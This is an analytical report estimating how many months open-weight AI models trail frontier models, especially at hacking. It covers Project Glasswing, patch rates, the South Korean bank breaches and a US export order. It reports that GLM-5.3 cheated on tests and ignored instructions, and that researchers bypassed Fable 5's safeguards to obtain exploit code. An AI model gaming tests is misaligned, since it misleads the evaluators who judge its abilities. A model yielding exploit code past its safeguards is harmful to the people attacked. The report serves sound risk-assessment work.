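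Small differences in score can change the estimated lag by months. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had scored 150.0. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, it would have matched GPT-5 and its lag would have been over eight months, while 3.6 points more would have matched Claude Opus 4.6 and cut the lag to about two and a half months. Both scores are within Epoch AI's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6, which runs from 148.4 to 159.3.

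That probably overstates the uncertainty, because the models took many of the same tests and some errors will cancel. Still, an average over several releases is more reliable than the lag of any one model. Epoch AI's average lag for the most capable open-weight models was four months between January and May 2026.

The lag at release also understates how long most capabilities stay scarce. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's index, and its publication made capabilities up to that level available, including some that leaders had reached much earlier. Claude Fable 5 passed 323 on 9 June. If no other open-weight model reached 323 before November, capabilities at that level stayed scarce for almost five months, more than twice Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag.

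### Which dates to count from and to

Leaders have a model before they sell it, so a follower's lag can be measured from when the leader finishes the model internally, gives selected customers access, or releases it to everyone. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it the following April. A follower that matched o3 would be almost four months further behind if its lag were measured from the announcement instead of the release.

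Outsiders seldom learn when a company finished a model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview from the much stronger one that Anthropic gave to selected organisations on 7 April 2026. The early version was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April. Judged by public releases, that level of ability dates from 23 April, but Anthropic had it at least 16 days earlier, and perhaps much earlier. Raschka counts only models that the public could use, and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

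The measured lag also depends on the end date. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). The model's lag was 52 days when paid access began and 64 when the weights came out. By 3 December, Raschka put it at 93 days, because the best open-weight model's lag keeps growing until a better one replaces it.

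For misuse, the lag should usually be measured to the date the weights are published, provided that the developer monitors its paid service and bans users who abuse it before then. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were published, and its safeguards never stopped it from attempting the attacks they set, so an attacker with a Moonshot account might not have needed to wait for the weights.

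The wait is longer for someone who can't rent data-centre chips. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

For a defender, the most useful measure of the lag starts when someone outside the lab could begin preparing and ends when attackers could use the ability unsupervised. Fasano and colleagues measure it roughly this way when they say that models like GLM-5.3 arrived five months after Mythos Preview's limited release.

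### GLM-5.2 on six tests

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and several groups tested it within weeks. CAISI made one index of overall ability and another of hacking ability. AISI tested it on short hacking tasks and a simulated company network. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares models on Artificial Analysis's main index, and Z.ai published its own coding results.

| Test | GLM-5.2 performed like | Lag |
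|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's coding results | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Hacking index | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall index | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated company network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 did as well as the leading American models in their tests of finding software flaws and investigating attacks, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

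Easy tests explain some of the spread. CAISI's assessment included three sets of school mathematics problems on which every model scored 95 per cent or more. These problems can't be used to measure a lag, because the leaders have almost no room to score higher. CAISI also used a harder test, PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on it, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 80 per cent.

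PortBench is also private, so no developer could have trained on its questions. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse on it than Opus 4.6, an older model than the two Z.ai had chosen for comparison. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 tests, with open models four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Estimates based on public tests therefore probably understate the lag.

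CAISI combines its results using item response theory, a method that examiners developed for comparing students. It gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. CAISI fitted its overall index to 35 models and 15 tests. On its published scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model that solves half of a set of tasks would solve about 91 per cent of them if it scored 400 points higher. The method can rank models evaluated on different tests, so it allows comparisons over several years. But it gives each model a single number, which is misleading for a model that is much better at some things than others.

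### What the hacking tests found

The newsletter Interconnects called Kimi K3 a true frontier model and reported that it ranked second on one general index and third on another. A week after the model's launch, the British and American institutes reported that it was well behind the leaders at hacking.

AISI had published its study of earlier open-weight models the same month. The study used 70 short tasks that test skills such as attacking websites and working out what a compiled program does. Some suit people with little security knowledge, while others are meant for experts with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months before it, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind.

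AISI's simulated network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the best models at hacking even then. AISI's headline figure of four to seven months therefore describes only the best open-weight model, and others were further behind.

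AISI says it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It considers the comparison on simulated networks weaker than the one on short tasks because it has fewer networks. It also notes that the networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. This makes every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-run company, but it should affect the lag less, since all the models had the same advantage.

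The study's timing is a bigger problem. GLM-5.2 matched leaders' models from February 2026 and earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and AISI says its results can't predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. A four-month lag behind February's models therefore doesn't mean followers would match April's by August.

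The next test case, Kimi K3, reached step 17 on average on the simulated network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so six and seven times.

Kimi K3 did worse on ExploitBench. The test gives credit for each of 16 abilities on the way to a full attack on Chrome, and Kimi K3's score of 32 per cent consisted entirely of partial credit. In none of the 41 tasks did it gain the ability to run any code it chose, which is the most serious outcome. The best American models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3's true success rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent, because a model with that rate would fail all 41 tasks about 5 per cent of the time. An attacker who can try hundreds of times might therefore sometimes succeed.

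The two institutes called these results preliminary and did not estimate the lag in months. CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 to be on a par with Opus 4.6, released in early February, at hacking, and Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both tests. As a rough estimate, that would put Kimi K3 less than six months behind when its weights were released in late July. On Raschka's general index, it was about three months behind.

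*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, gives the most recent estimate for hacking. It found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. In June the index drew on about fifteen tests, most of them about building attacks. The result is somewhat less alarming than the comparison with Mythos Preview alone, perhaps because the index also includes skills such as moving through a whole network. The estimate is also uncertain. In the June version of the index, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months.

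### Whether the gap is closing

AISI's study is the main evidence that followers are catching up at hacking. It found a shorter lag than the six to ten months AISI had measured in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Barry's figure, from three months after the study, is six to seven months, which doesn't continue the fall. It doesn't show that the lag has grown again, because the two groups used different tests.

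On general tests, the lag can change sharply with a single release. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that it was widest, at 9.8 months, when DeepSeek V3 came out in December 2024. DeepSeek released R1, one of the first open-weight models to reason step by step before answering, a few weeks later, and *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around then. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind, which implies that open models covered about six months of the leaders' progress in a few weeks. Followers therefore appear to catch up rapidly if the trend is measured from December 2024, but to lose ground if it is measured from January 2025.

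Comparisons over several years are also difficult because tests become too easy for newer models. The research firm SemiAnalysis uses each period's own tests and sets the best result in each period to 100. This allows fair comparisons within a period, but a ten-point gap in 2023 may represent a very different amount of progress from a ten-point gap in 2026.

Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. These figures and Raschka's suggest a lag of roughly two to five months on public general tests since R1, with no clear trend. Epoch AI found a longer lag, about seven months, on the less familiar task of reasoning about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

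### Why a cheaper model can matter more than the lag suggests

A lag measures differences in what models can do, but not in their cost. AISI also compared costs, using the developers' advertised prices. Its cost figures for short tasks include only the tasks that both models solved every time.

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack, Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 | $46 |
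| Network attack, Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 | $1.19 |
| Short task, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Short task, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ. Willison notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

A low price lets an attacker try again. If a model succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

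1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

One attempt at a network attack costs $85 with Opus, and the same money buys 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A model that succeeded only once in 50 attempts would have a 76 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 71. Repeated attempts don't help if the model can't do the task at all, and a real company would probably notice dozens of failed break-ins. Repetition works best where the attacker can practise unobserved, for example by building an attack against a copy of a browser on their own computer. Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to do this with Firefox, and each working attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

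Low prices also let a model work on a problem for longer. Lyptus Research measures hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. According to the summary in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3 Codex reached 3.1 hours on this measure, and 10.5 hours when the researchers reran its failures with a limit of ten million tokens.

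For models released since 2024, the same study found that this length doubled every 5.7 months. The larger budget was therefore worth

5.7 × log₂(10.5 / 3.1) ≈ 10 months

of progress, more than the lag in most of the measurements above. This is one result for one model, and people who use the leaders' models can raise their budgets too. But an attacker with a fixed amount of money can buy far more tokens from a cheap follower, which may make up for several months of lag. Defenders can use the same cheap models to search their own software.

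### Why Chinese founders describe a larger gap

In May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that China was two years behind the United States because it was short of computing power, according to Cheung and Wang. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, had said in January that the gap in both performance and computing power might not have narrowed.

Liang's estimate of two years and Raschka's of three months can both be right, because they measure different things. If American computing power grows about four and a half times a year, it grows twentyfold in two years. A country with five per cent of America's computing power, which is Liang's figure for China, is then two years behind on that measure, however well its models score. Liang was also speaking to investors whose money would buy chips, so he had a reason to stress the shortage.

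Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3 because it didn't have enough computing power to serve them. Such a shortage can keep a company with a successful model from matching a leader's sales, even if it matches the leader's test scores.

Tang's claim also covers performance, and it fits the evidence better than it first appears to. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag was slightly longer in May 2026 than in October 2025. The leaders' unreleased models widen the gap that he and Liang have to close. If a leader finishes a model three months before releasing it, a follower that matches it three months after the release is six months behind.

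For judging misuse, the lag in test scores is still the better measure.

### Long tasks and biology

Followers seem further behind on long tasks that a model must do on its own. AISI found a lag of almost seven months on the simulated network and four months on short tasks. GLM-5.2 also did badly on PortBench, which requires a model to rebuild a whole program. The Lyptus study put GLM-5, an earlier model, 5.7 months behind.

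This evidence comes from a few tests, and AISI can't tell why a model stalls. It may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or have the skill but lose track of a long plan. The reason affects how long the gap will last. Attackers could make up for poor planning with better software around the model, or by having a person direct it at the difficult points, but neither would give it a skill it lacks.

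Much less is known about the lag in biology. To measure it, testers would need to get leaders' and followers' models to answer the same dangerous questions, and have experts check the answers. In CAISI's biology test, GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive questions than American models did, and in more detail, but CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct.

The gap looks small on general science. GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent on graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, about the same as Opus 4.8 and two points below Mythos Preview. On olympiad science problems it scored 75 per cent, compared with 80 for Opus 4.8 and 83 for Mythos Preview. Helping someone make a pathogen takes much more than textbook biology, and these tests don't cover the practical problems that would arise in a laboratory.

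The safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on biology tasks that could serve good or bad purposes. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI put the model a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology, and said it refused none of the tasks.

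## What five months of lead time bought: Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

A lag gives defenders time, but how much that helps depends on how they use it. The best-documented case is the period between Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and Z.ai's publication of GLM-5.3's weights.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the announcement | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits it to Project Glasswing |
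| 22 May | 45 | Anthropic reports more than 10,000 serious flaws found |
| 14 August | 129 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 |
| About 28 August | 143 | Z.ai publishes the weights, after a two-week hold |
| 17 September | 163 | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3 |
| 29 September | 175 | Anthropic publishes its own assessment |
| 30 September | 176 | Breaches at South Korean financial companies come to light |

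Z.ai's announcement gave defenders two weeks' warning before attackers could download GLM-5.3. Defenders who waited for CAISI's assessment got it almost three weeks after the model became available.

### A restriction that no law required

Anthropic itself decided to restrict the release. Fasano and colleagues write that the company "chose" a limited release because it expected other models to gain the same ability and wanted to give defenders a head start. The day after the announcement, The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic had concluded the model's capabilities were too significant for a public release. California's SB 53, already in force, would have allowed a general release.

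The case is therefore better evidence about restrictions than about laws that impose them. Anthropic picked its own partners and could have ended the arrangement at any time. A regulator would have to deal with companies that wanted to sell. But a law could also have covered OpenAI, which released GPT-5.5, another strong hacking model, sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement.

### How close GLM-5.3 came

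In Anthropic's comparison of the two models, GLM-5.3 built working exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack a system) in 50 of 410 attempts, or about 12 per cent, and Mythos Preview in 56, or about 14 per cent, according to Blog Donweb's *GLM-5.3*. If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by six or more successes over half the time, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview was better at this task.

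Z.ai chose a harder comparison, with Anthropic's later Mythos 5. The table gives the scores Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws, while the other two test whether it can build attacks.

| Z.ai's results | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, shorter time limit | 105 tasks | 181 tasks |
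| ExploitGym, six hours | 130 tasks | 247 tasks |

GLM-5.3 equalled Mythos 5 at finding known flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. With a longer time limit, Mythos 5 solved 66 more ExploitGym tasks and GLM-5.3 solved 25 more, which fits the evidence that followers are further behind on long tasks.

Z.ai doesn't seem to have understated Mythos 5's ability. Its ExploitBench figure for the model is close to what the British and American institutes found for the best American models in July. If the two sets of results are comparable, GLM-5.3 also beat Kimi K3, released a few weeks earlier, by more than 20 points.

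Both companies had commercial reasons to present GLM-5.3 as powerful. Z.ai was advertising it. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, sells closed models and had defended its own restriction by predicting that such a model would soon arrive. Independent tests are therefore especially useful here:

- CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano and colleagues.
- Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).
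- Irregular, an AI security research firm, had it attempt 13 simulated attacks with several stages. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though it still trailed the leaders. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) gives these results.

These tests confirm that GLM-5.3 was a large improvement over earlier open-weight models, but they give less support to the claim that it equalled Mythos Preview in every kind of hacking. On the broader index that Barry used, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models.

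In separate tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it cheated on some of the tests. A tester who counts only correct answers could overestimate such a model's skill, though a criminal wouldn't care whether it had followed the rules.

Fasano and colleagues also found that the published model's safeguards were weak.

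### Who could use Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing began with twelve large technology partners, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. By 22 May there were about 50 partners, and Anthropic later added around 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Together they are a small fraction of the organisations that run or maintain important software, but when a partner fixes a flaw in a widely used product, such as an operating system, every customer who installs the update benefits.

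The volunteers who maintain open-source software mostly received reports from Anthropic without being able to run the model themselves. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai criticized this arrangement when it launched GLM-5.3, arguing that smaller security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools. It offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. But Z.ai also gave selected security partners access first, and small teams got the weights on the same day as attackers.

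### Flaws found and flaws fixed

In an update on 22 May, less than a third of the way through the 143 days, Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in important software. It added that progress was now limited by how quickly people could check, report and fix the flaws.

The clearest figures on fixes concern the flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers of open-source software. The May figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance. The September figures come from an analysis of Anthropic's public ledger, five months into the project, by VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws.

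| | 22 May | Early September |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, excluding withdrawn reports and duplicates in September | 1,596 | 2,298 |
| Confirmed as fixed | 97 | 202 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 9% |

If the two counts cover the same kind of report, maintainers fixed about 30 flaws a month over the summer. At that rate they would need almost six years to fix the 2,096 that were still open, even if nobody reported new ones. The reported flaws were only a small part of what the models had found. VulnCheck puts the fixed flaws at 0.8 per cent of all findings, which implies a total of around 26,000, probably including minor and unconfirmed ones.

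These numbers understate what the project achieved because they leave out some fixes, possibly including the most important ones. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without telling the person who reported it. A large company that used Mythos Preview on its own products had no need to report the results to an outside maintainer, so its fixes may not appear in the ledger.

Maintainers also seem to have fixed the worst flaws first. A longform.social post quoting Anthropic's May report says maintainers had fixed 75 (14 per cent) of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs Anthropic had sent them. If those 530 were among the 1,596, maintainers had fixed only about 2 per cent of the rest. A few serious flaws are more useful to attackers than hundreds of minor ones, so the fixes probably gave more protection than the overall share suggests.

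Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design fixes. They were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-generated reports. The Italian firm noze's *GLM-5.3* gives an example of how much checking such reports can need. CyberGym's creators got 759 crashes from AI-written tests, and checking them by hand confirmed nine previously unknown flaws.

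Z.ai met the same bottleneck. On 18 August its ledger listed 2,436 flaws found by GLM models, of which it had disclosed 53 and was keeping 2,383 secret until the software's makers could fix them. Axios reports that Z.ai rated more than 1,000 of its findings critical or high and that some were in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. It isn't known how many of these flaws Anthropic had also found. If the overlap is large, an attacker with GLM-5.3 could find many of the flaws that Glasswing had reported but maintainers hadn't yet fixed.

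Extra months would have helped most if maintainers had also had more people. At 30 fixes a month, another two months of restriction would have produced roughly 60 more fixes. Doubling, from the start, the number of people who could check reports and write fixes might have produced over a hundred more in the same 143 days, without delaying any model. That estimate assumes the work is easy to divide, which is optimistic for a small project that only two or three people understand.

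### From a published fix to an installed one

A fix protects only the computers it is installed on. Nobody appears to have published how many Glasswing fixes users had installed by September. General data on how fast organisations patch are not encouraging. Most attacks exploit known flaws that companies haven't patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

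The same article describes how quickly a leading model could turn a public fix into an attack. Researchers gave Mythos fixes for flaws that had become public after its training data ended. It built working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. It also built 8 attacks on the core of Windows, each in less than six hours.

In June, only organisations Anthropic had approved could do this with Mythos. By 29 October, Ament and colleagues had done it with GLM-5.3 for six Firefox releases, according to Epoch AI's summary of their study. Even careful users were exposed between the publication of a fix and the release of the update, because they had nothing to install yet.

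The study suggests that a fix was worth more before the end of August than after. If Firefox's developer published a fix in June and users installed it in July, attackers with GLM-5.3 couldn't use it against them. A fix published in October could give the same attackers a new way to break in for several days. Software makers can shorten that period by publishing a fix and sending out the update at the same time, but this is difficult for open-source projects because they develop their software in public.

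Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) describes an attacker who built a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw became public and then used it against government customers of the security firm Dream. Many organisations take longer than that just to approve an update. Experts told Axios they expected attackers to benefit from AI two to three years before defenders did. If they are right, a five-month head start covers only part of that period.

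Some large software companies did change their practices while Mythos Preview was restricted. According to Brinqa, which sells software for managing flaws, Microsoft confirmed in July that it had its own AI system for finding flaws, Oracle released the largest quarterly update in its history, and Adobe began to publish fixes twice a month. Brinqa presents these steps as a response to Anthropic's announcement. If so, the benefits of the public warning extended beyond the companies that had access to the model, and the new systems will still be useful against the next such model.

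### The South Korean bank breaches

The most serious known attacks since GLM-5.3's publication hit South Korean financial companies in late September and early October. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that at least seven institutions lost data on at least 68,000 people and calls this the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. Shinhan Bank said the attack affected about 25,000 customers and exposed names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89.

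The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese open-source program that uses a language model to probe networks for weaknesses. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) describes a report in which the security company CrowdStrike concluded that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can run other companies' models.

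The evidence for these claims varies in strength. The banks themselves reported the thefts, and investigators found traces of ARTEX (Lee, 2026, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*). The list of models comes from CrowdStrike. The attacker's identity is unknown. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably spoke Chinese and wanted money, and it found a CV that the attacker had asked the AI to write. But the details may be invented, because the attacker first gave a birth date that implied an age of 19 and later an age of 26. Police haven't said whether one person or a group was responsible.

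It is also unclear how much GLM-5.3 contributed. The public account doesn't connect GLM-5.3 sessions to any particular theft, and ARTEX's main model came from a different company. A longer restriction on Mythos Preview would therefore probably have made no difference to these banks. DeepSeek's models were already public, and models weaker than GLM-5.3 can get into a poorly protected network. The head of South Korea's financial regulator told parliament that the response to AI-assisted attacks had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas".

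South Korea's own rules may have kept defenders from using some of their lead time. Banks there must keep their internal networks separate from the internet, which makes it hard to use outside AI services to look for flaws. Regulators had been discussing an exception for security work since June and were still considering it on 8 October, after the breaches. Wider access to Mythos Preview would have done little for a bank that wasn't allowed to connect to it.

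### Other signs of harm

Attackers were already using open models before GLM-5.3's weights were public. In the week the model was announced, researchers at Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios.

Others expected more damage than has appeared so far. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 28 April 2026) predicted that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would probably increase over the following months. Brinqa's analysis of data up to September found record numbers of new flaws but no rise in the number that attackers were using. On 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Nathan Lambert noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. The next day, CrowdStrike linked it to the South Korean attacks.

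This is weak evidence that the danger was exaggerated. Brinqa's data cover only about a month in which attackers could have had GLM-5.3, and victims often take longer than that to discover a break-in. Criminals also need time to build a new model into their tools. According to Burnham, reported AI-assisted attacks rose in November, after Brinqa's data end, though better reporting could explain part of the rise.

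Investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker used unless the attacker makes a mistake. In South Korea, the attacker left behind records of the AI sessions. A more careful criminal's break-in would look ordinary, so counts of attacks attributed to GLM-5.3 will always be too low.

### What might have happened without the restriction

The effect of Glasswing depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done. Releasing the weights in April would have given attackers the capability almost five months earlier, but Anthropic doesn't publish its models' weights, so avoiding that outcome wasn't an effect of the restriction.

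A more realistic alternative is that Anthropic would have sold Mythos Preview to everyone, with filters on dangerous requests. It later did something similar with Claude Fable 5, which was on general sale by 9 June and did better than GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests. So for about two months only approved organisations could use an Anthropic model this strong, and it took close to five months before anyone could run a model this strong without supervision. During those two months, the restriction protected defenders only from attackers who could have got past Anthropic's filters. It also kept the model from thousands of honest companies that might have used it to check their own software.

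Defenders might have found some of the 10,000 flaws without Mythos Preview. Axios reported in June that researchers could already find many such bugs by other means, and the security company Aisle said its AI system did better than Mythos in several tests. By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which approved organisations could use, had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on important tests. But defenders found more than 10,000 serious flaws in 45 days, and they probably would not have found most of them that quickly with the tools they had in March.

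The announcement may also have sped up the release of GLM-5.3. Z.ai trained the model to find flaws and presented it as a challenge to restricted models like Mythos. It might have done this anyway, since several companies' models were getting better at hacking. But if the publicity led Z.ai to release GLM-5.3 even one month earlier, defenders lost a month of the time that the restriction was meant to give them.

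Researchers could measure part of Project Glasswing's effect by running GLM-5.3 on the versions of important programs in use in April, then counting how many of the flaws it found had been fixed before the end of August. Comparing programs that Glasswing partners had checked with similar ones they hadn't would give a rough idea of how many fixes were due to the project. A large difference between the two groups would be much better evidence for restricting the next model than the number of flaws found.

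## Whether restrictions on leaders send users to foreign models

When a government or a company keeps a leading model off the market, honest customers lose access to it along with attackers. Critics of such restrictions expect many of those customers to switch to Chinese models. If they do, the leading developer loses revenue, and people move from monitored services to downloaded models.

Use of Chinese models is certainly growing. But these models are also cheap and getting better, so their growth doesn't by itself show displacement. The test is whether a restriction makes usage rise by more than price and quality would have raised it anyway. The best way to find out would be to compare customers who lost a model with similar customers who didn't:

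displacement = rise in Chinese models' share among affected customers − rise among unaffected customers.

If the share rose from 20 to 30 per cent in the first group and from 20 to 27 per cent in the second, the restriction would explain three of the ten points. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for an AI restriction. The closest thing to a natural experiment is an order the US government issued in June 2026.

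### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to partners in Project Glasswing. Three days later, an export-control directive barred all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale.

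The directive did not explain the danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the directive followed a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had made the model identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all succeeded. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, attackers could still get from a Chinese model whatever the order denied them.

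The government eased the order in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The more than 100 partners were all American companies or federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Glasswing partners in other countries had to keep waiting. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

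In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests and passes them to Opus 4.8.

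### How allies reacted

Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as having "no regional limits" (Davies, 2026, *What is GLM 5.2?*). The following Monday its shares rose by more than 30 per cent. The company said in a social media post that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people" (quoted in Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). Investors were reacting to both a strong new model and a rival's trouble, so we can't tell from the share price how much each contributed.

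America's allies talked mostly about independence. Sung Kim, founder of the South Korean developer Upstage, said his country needed to become as self-reliant as possible. Some European lawmakers cited Washington's power over the models, which they called a "kill switch", as an argument for European AI. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences. In the Axios article *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, an Emirati official said it was "too early to tell" how such orders would affect the spread of American technology.

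None of these reactions was a decision to adopt a Chinese model. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, did predict in the same article that much of the world would come to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin". He may be right, but he spoke within weeks of the order, before any government could have changed its purchasing much.

### What developers did while Fable 5 was offline

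Developers can switch models faster than governments can. Many use OpenRouter, a service that offers hundreds of models through one account. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a commentator's study of OpenRouter's traffic, gives each company's weekly share of the tokens users sent. The third row is the sum of the study's figures for DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent, Xiaomi and Z.ai.

| Share of OpenRouter traffic | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
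|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Five Chinese developers, including Z.ai | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The study concludes that Z.ai took most of what Anthropic lost. Yet the five Chinese developers' combined share fell slightly, which suggests that Z.ai gained largely at the expense of other Chinese companies. OpenAI gained 1.6 points over the same two weeks, about half of Anthropic's loss. However, the companies the study lists account for almost all the traffic in the first two weeks but only about 95 per cent in the last. If all the remainder went to other Chinese developers, the Chinese share rose by about three points rather than falling.

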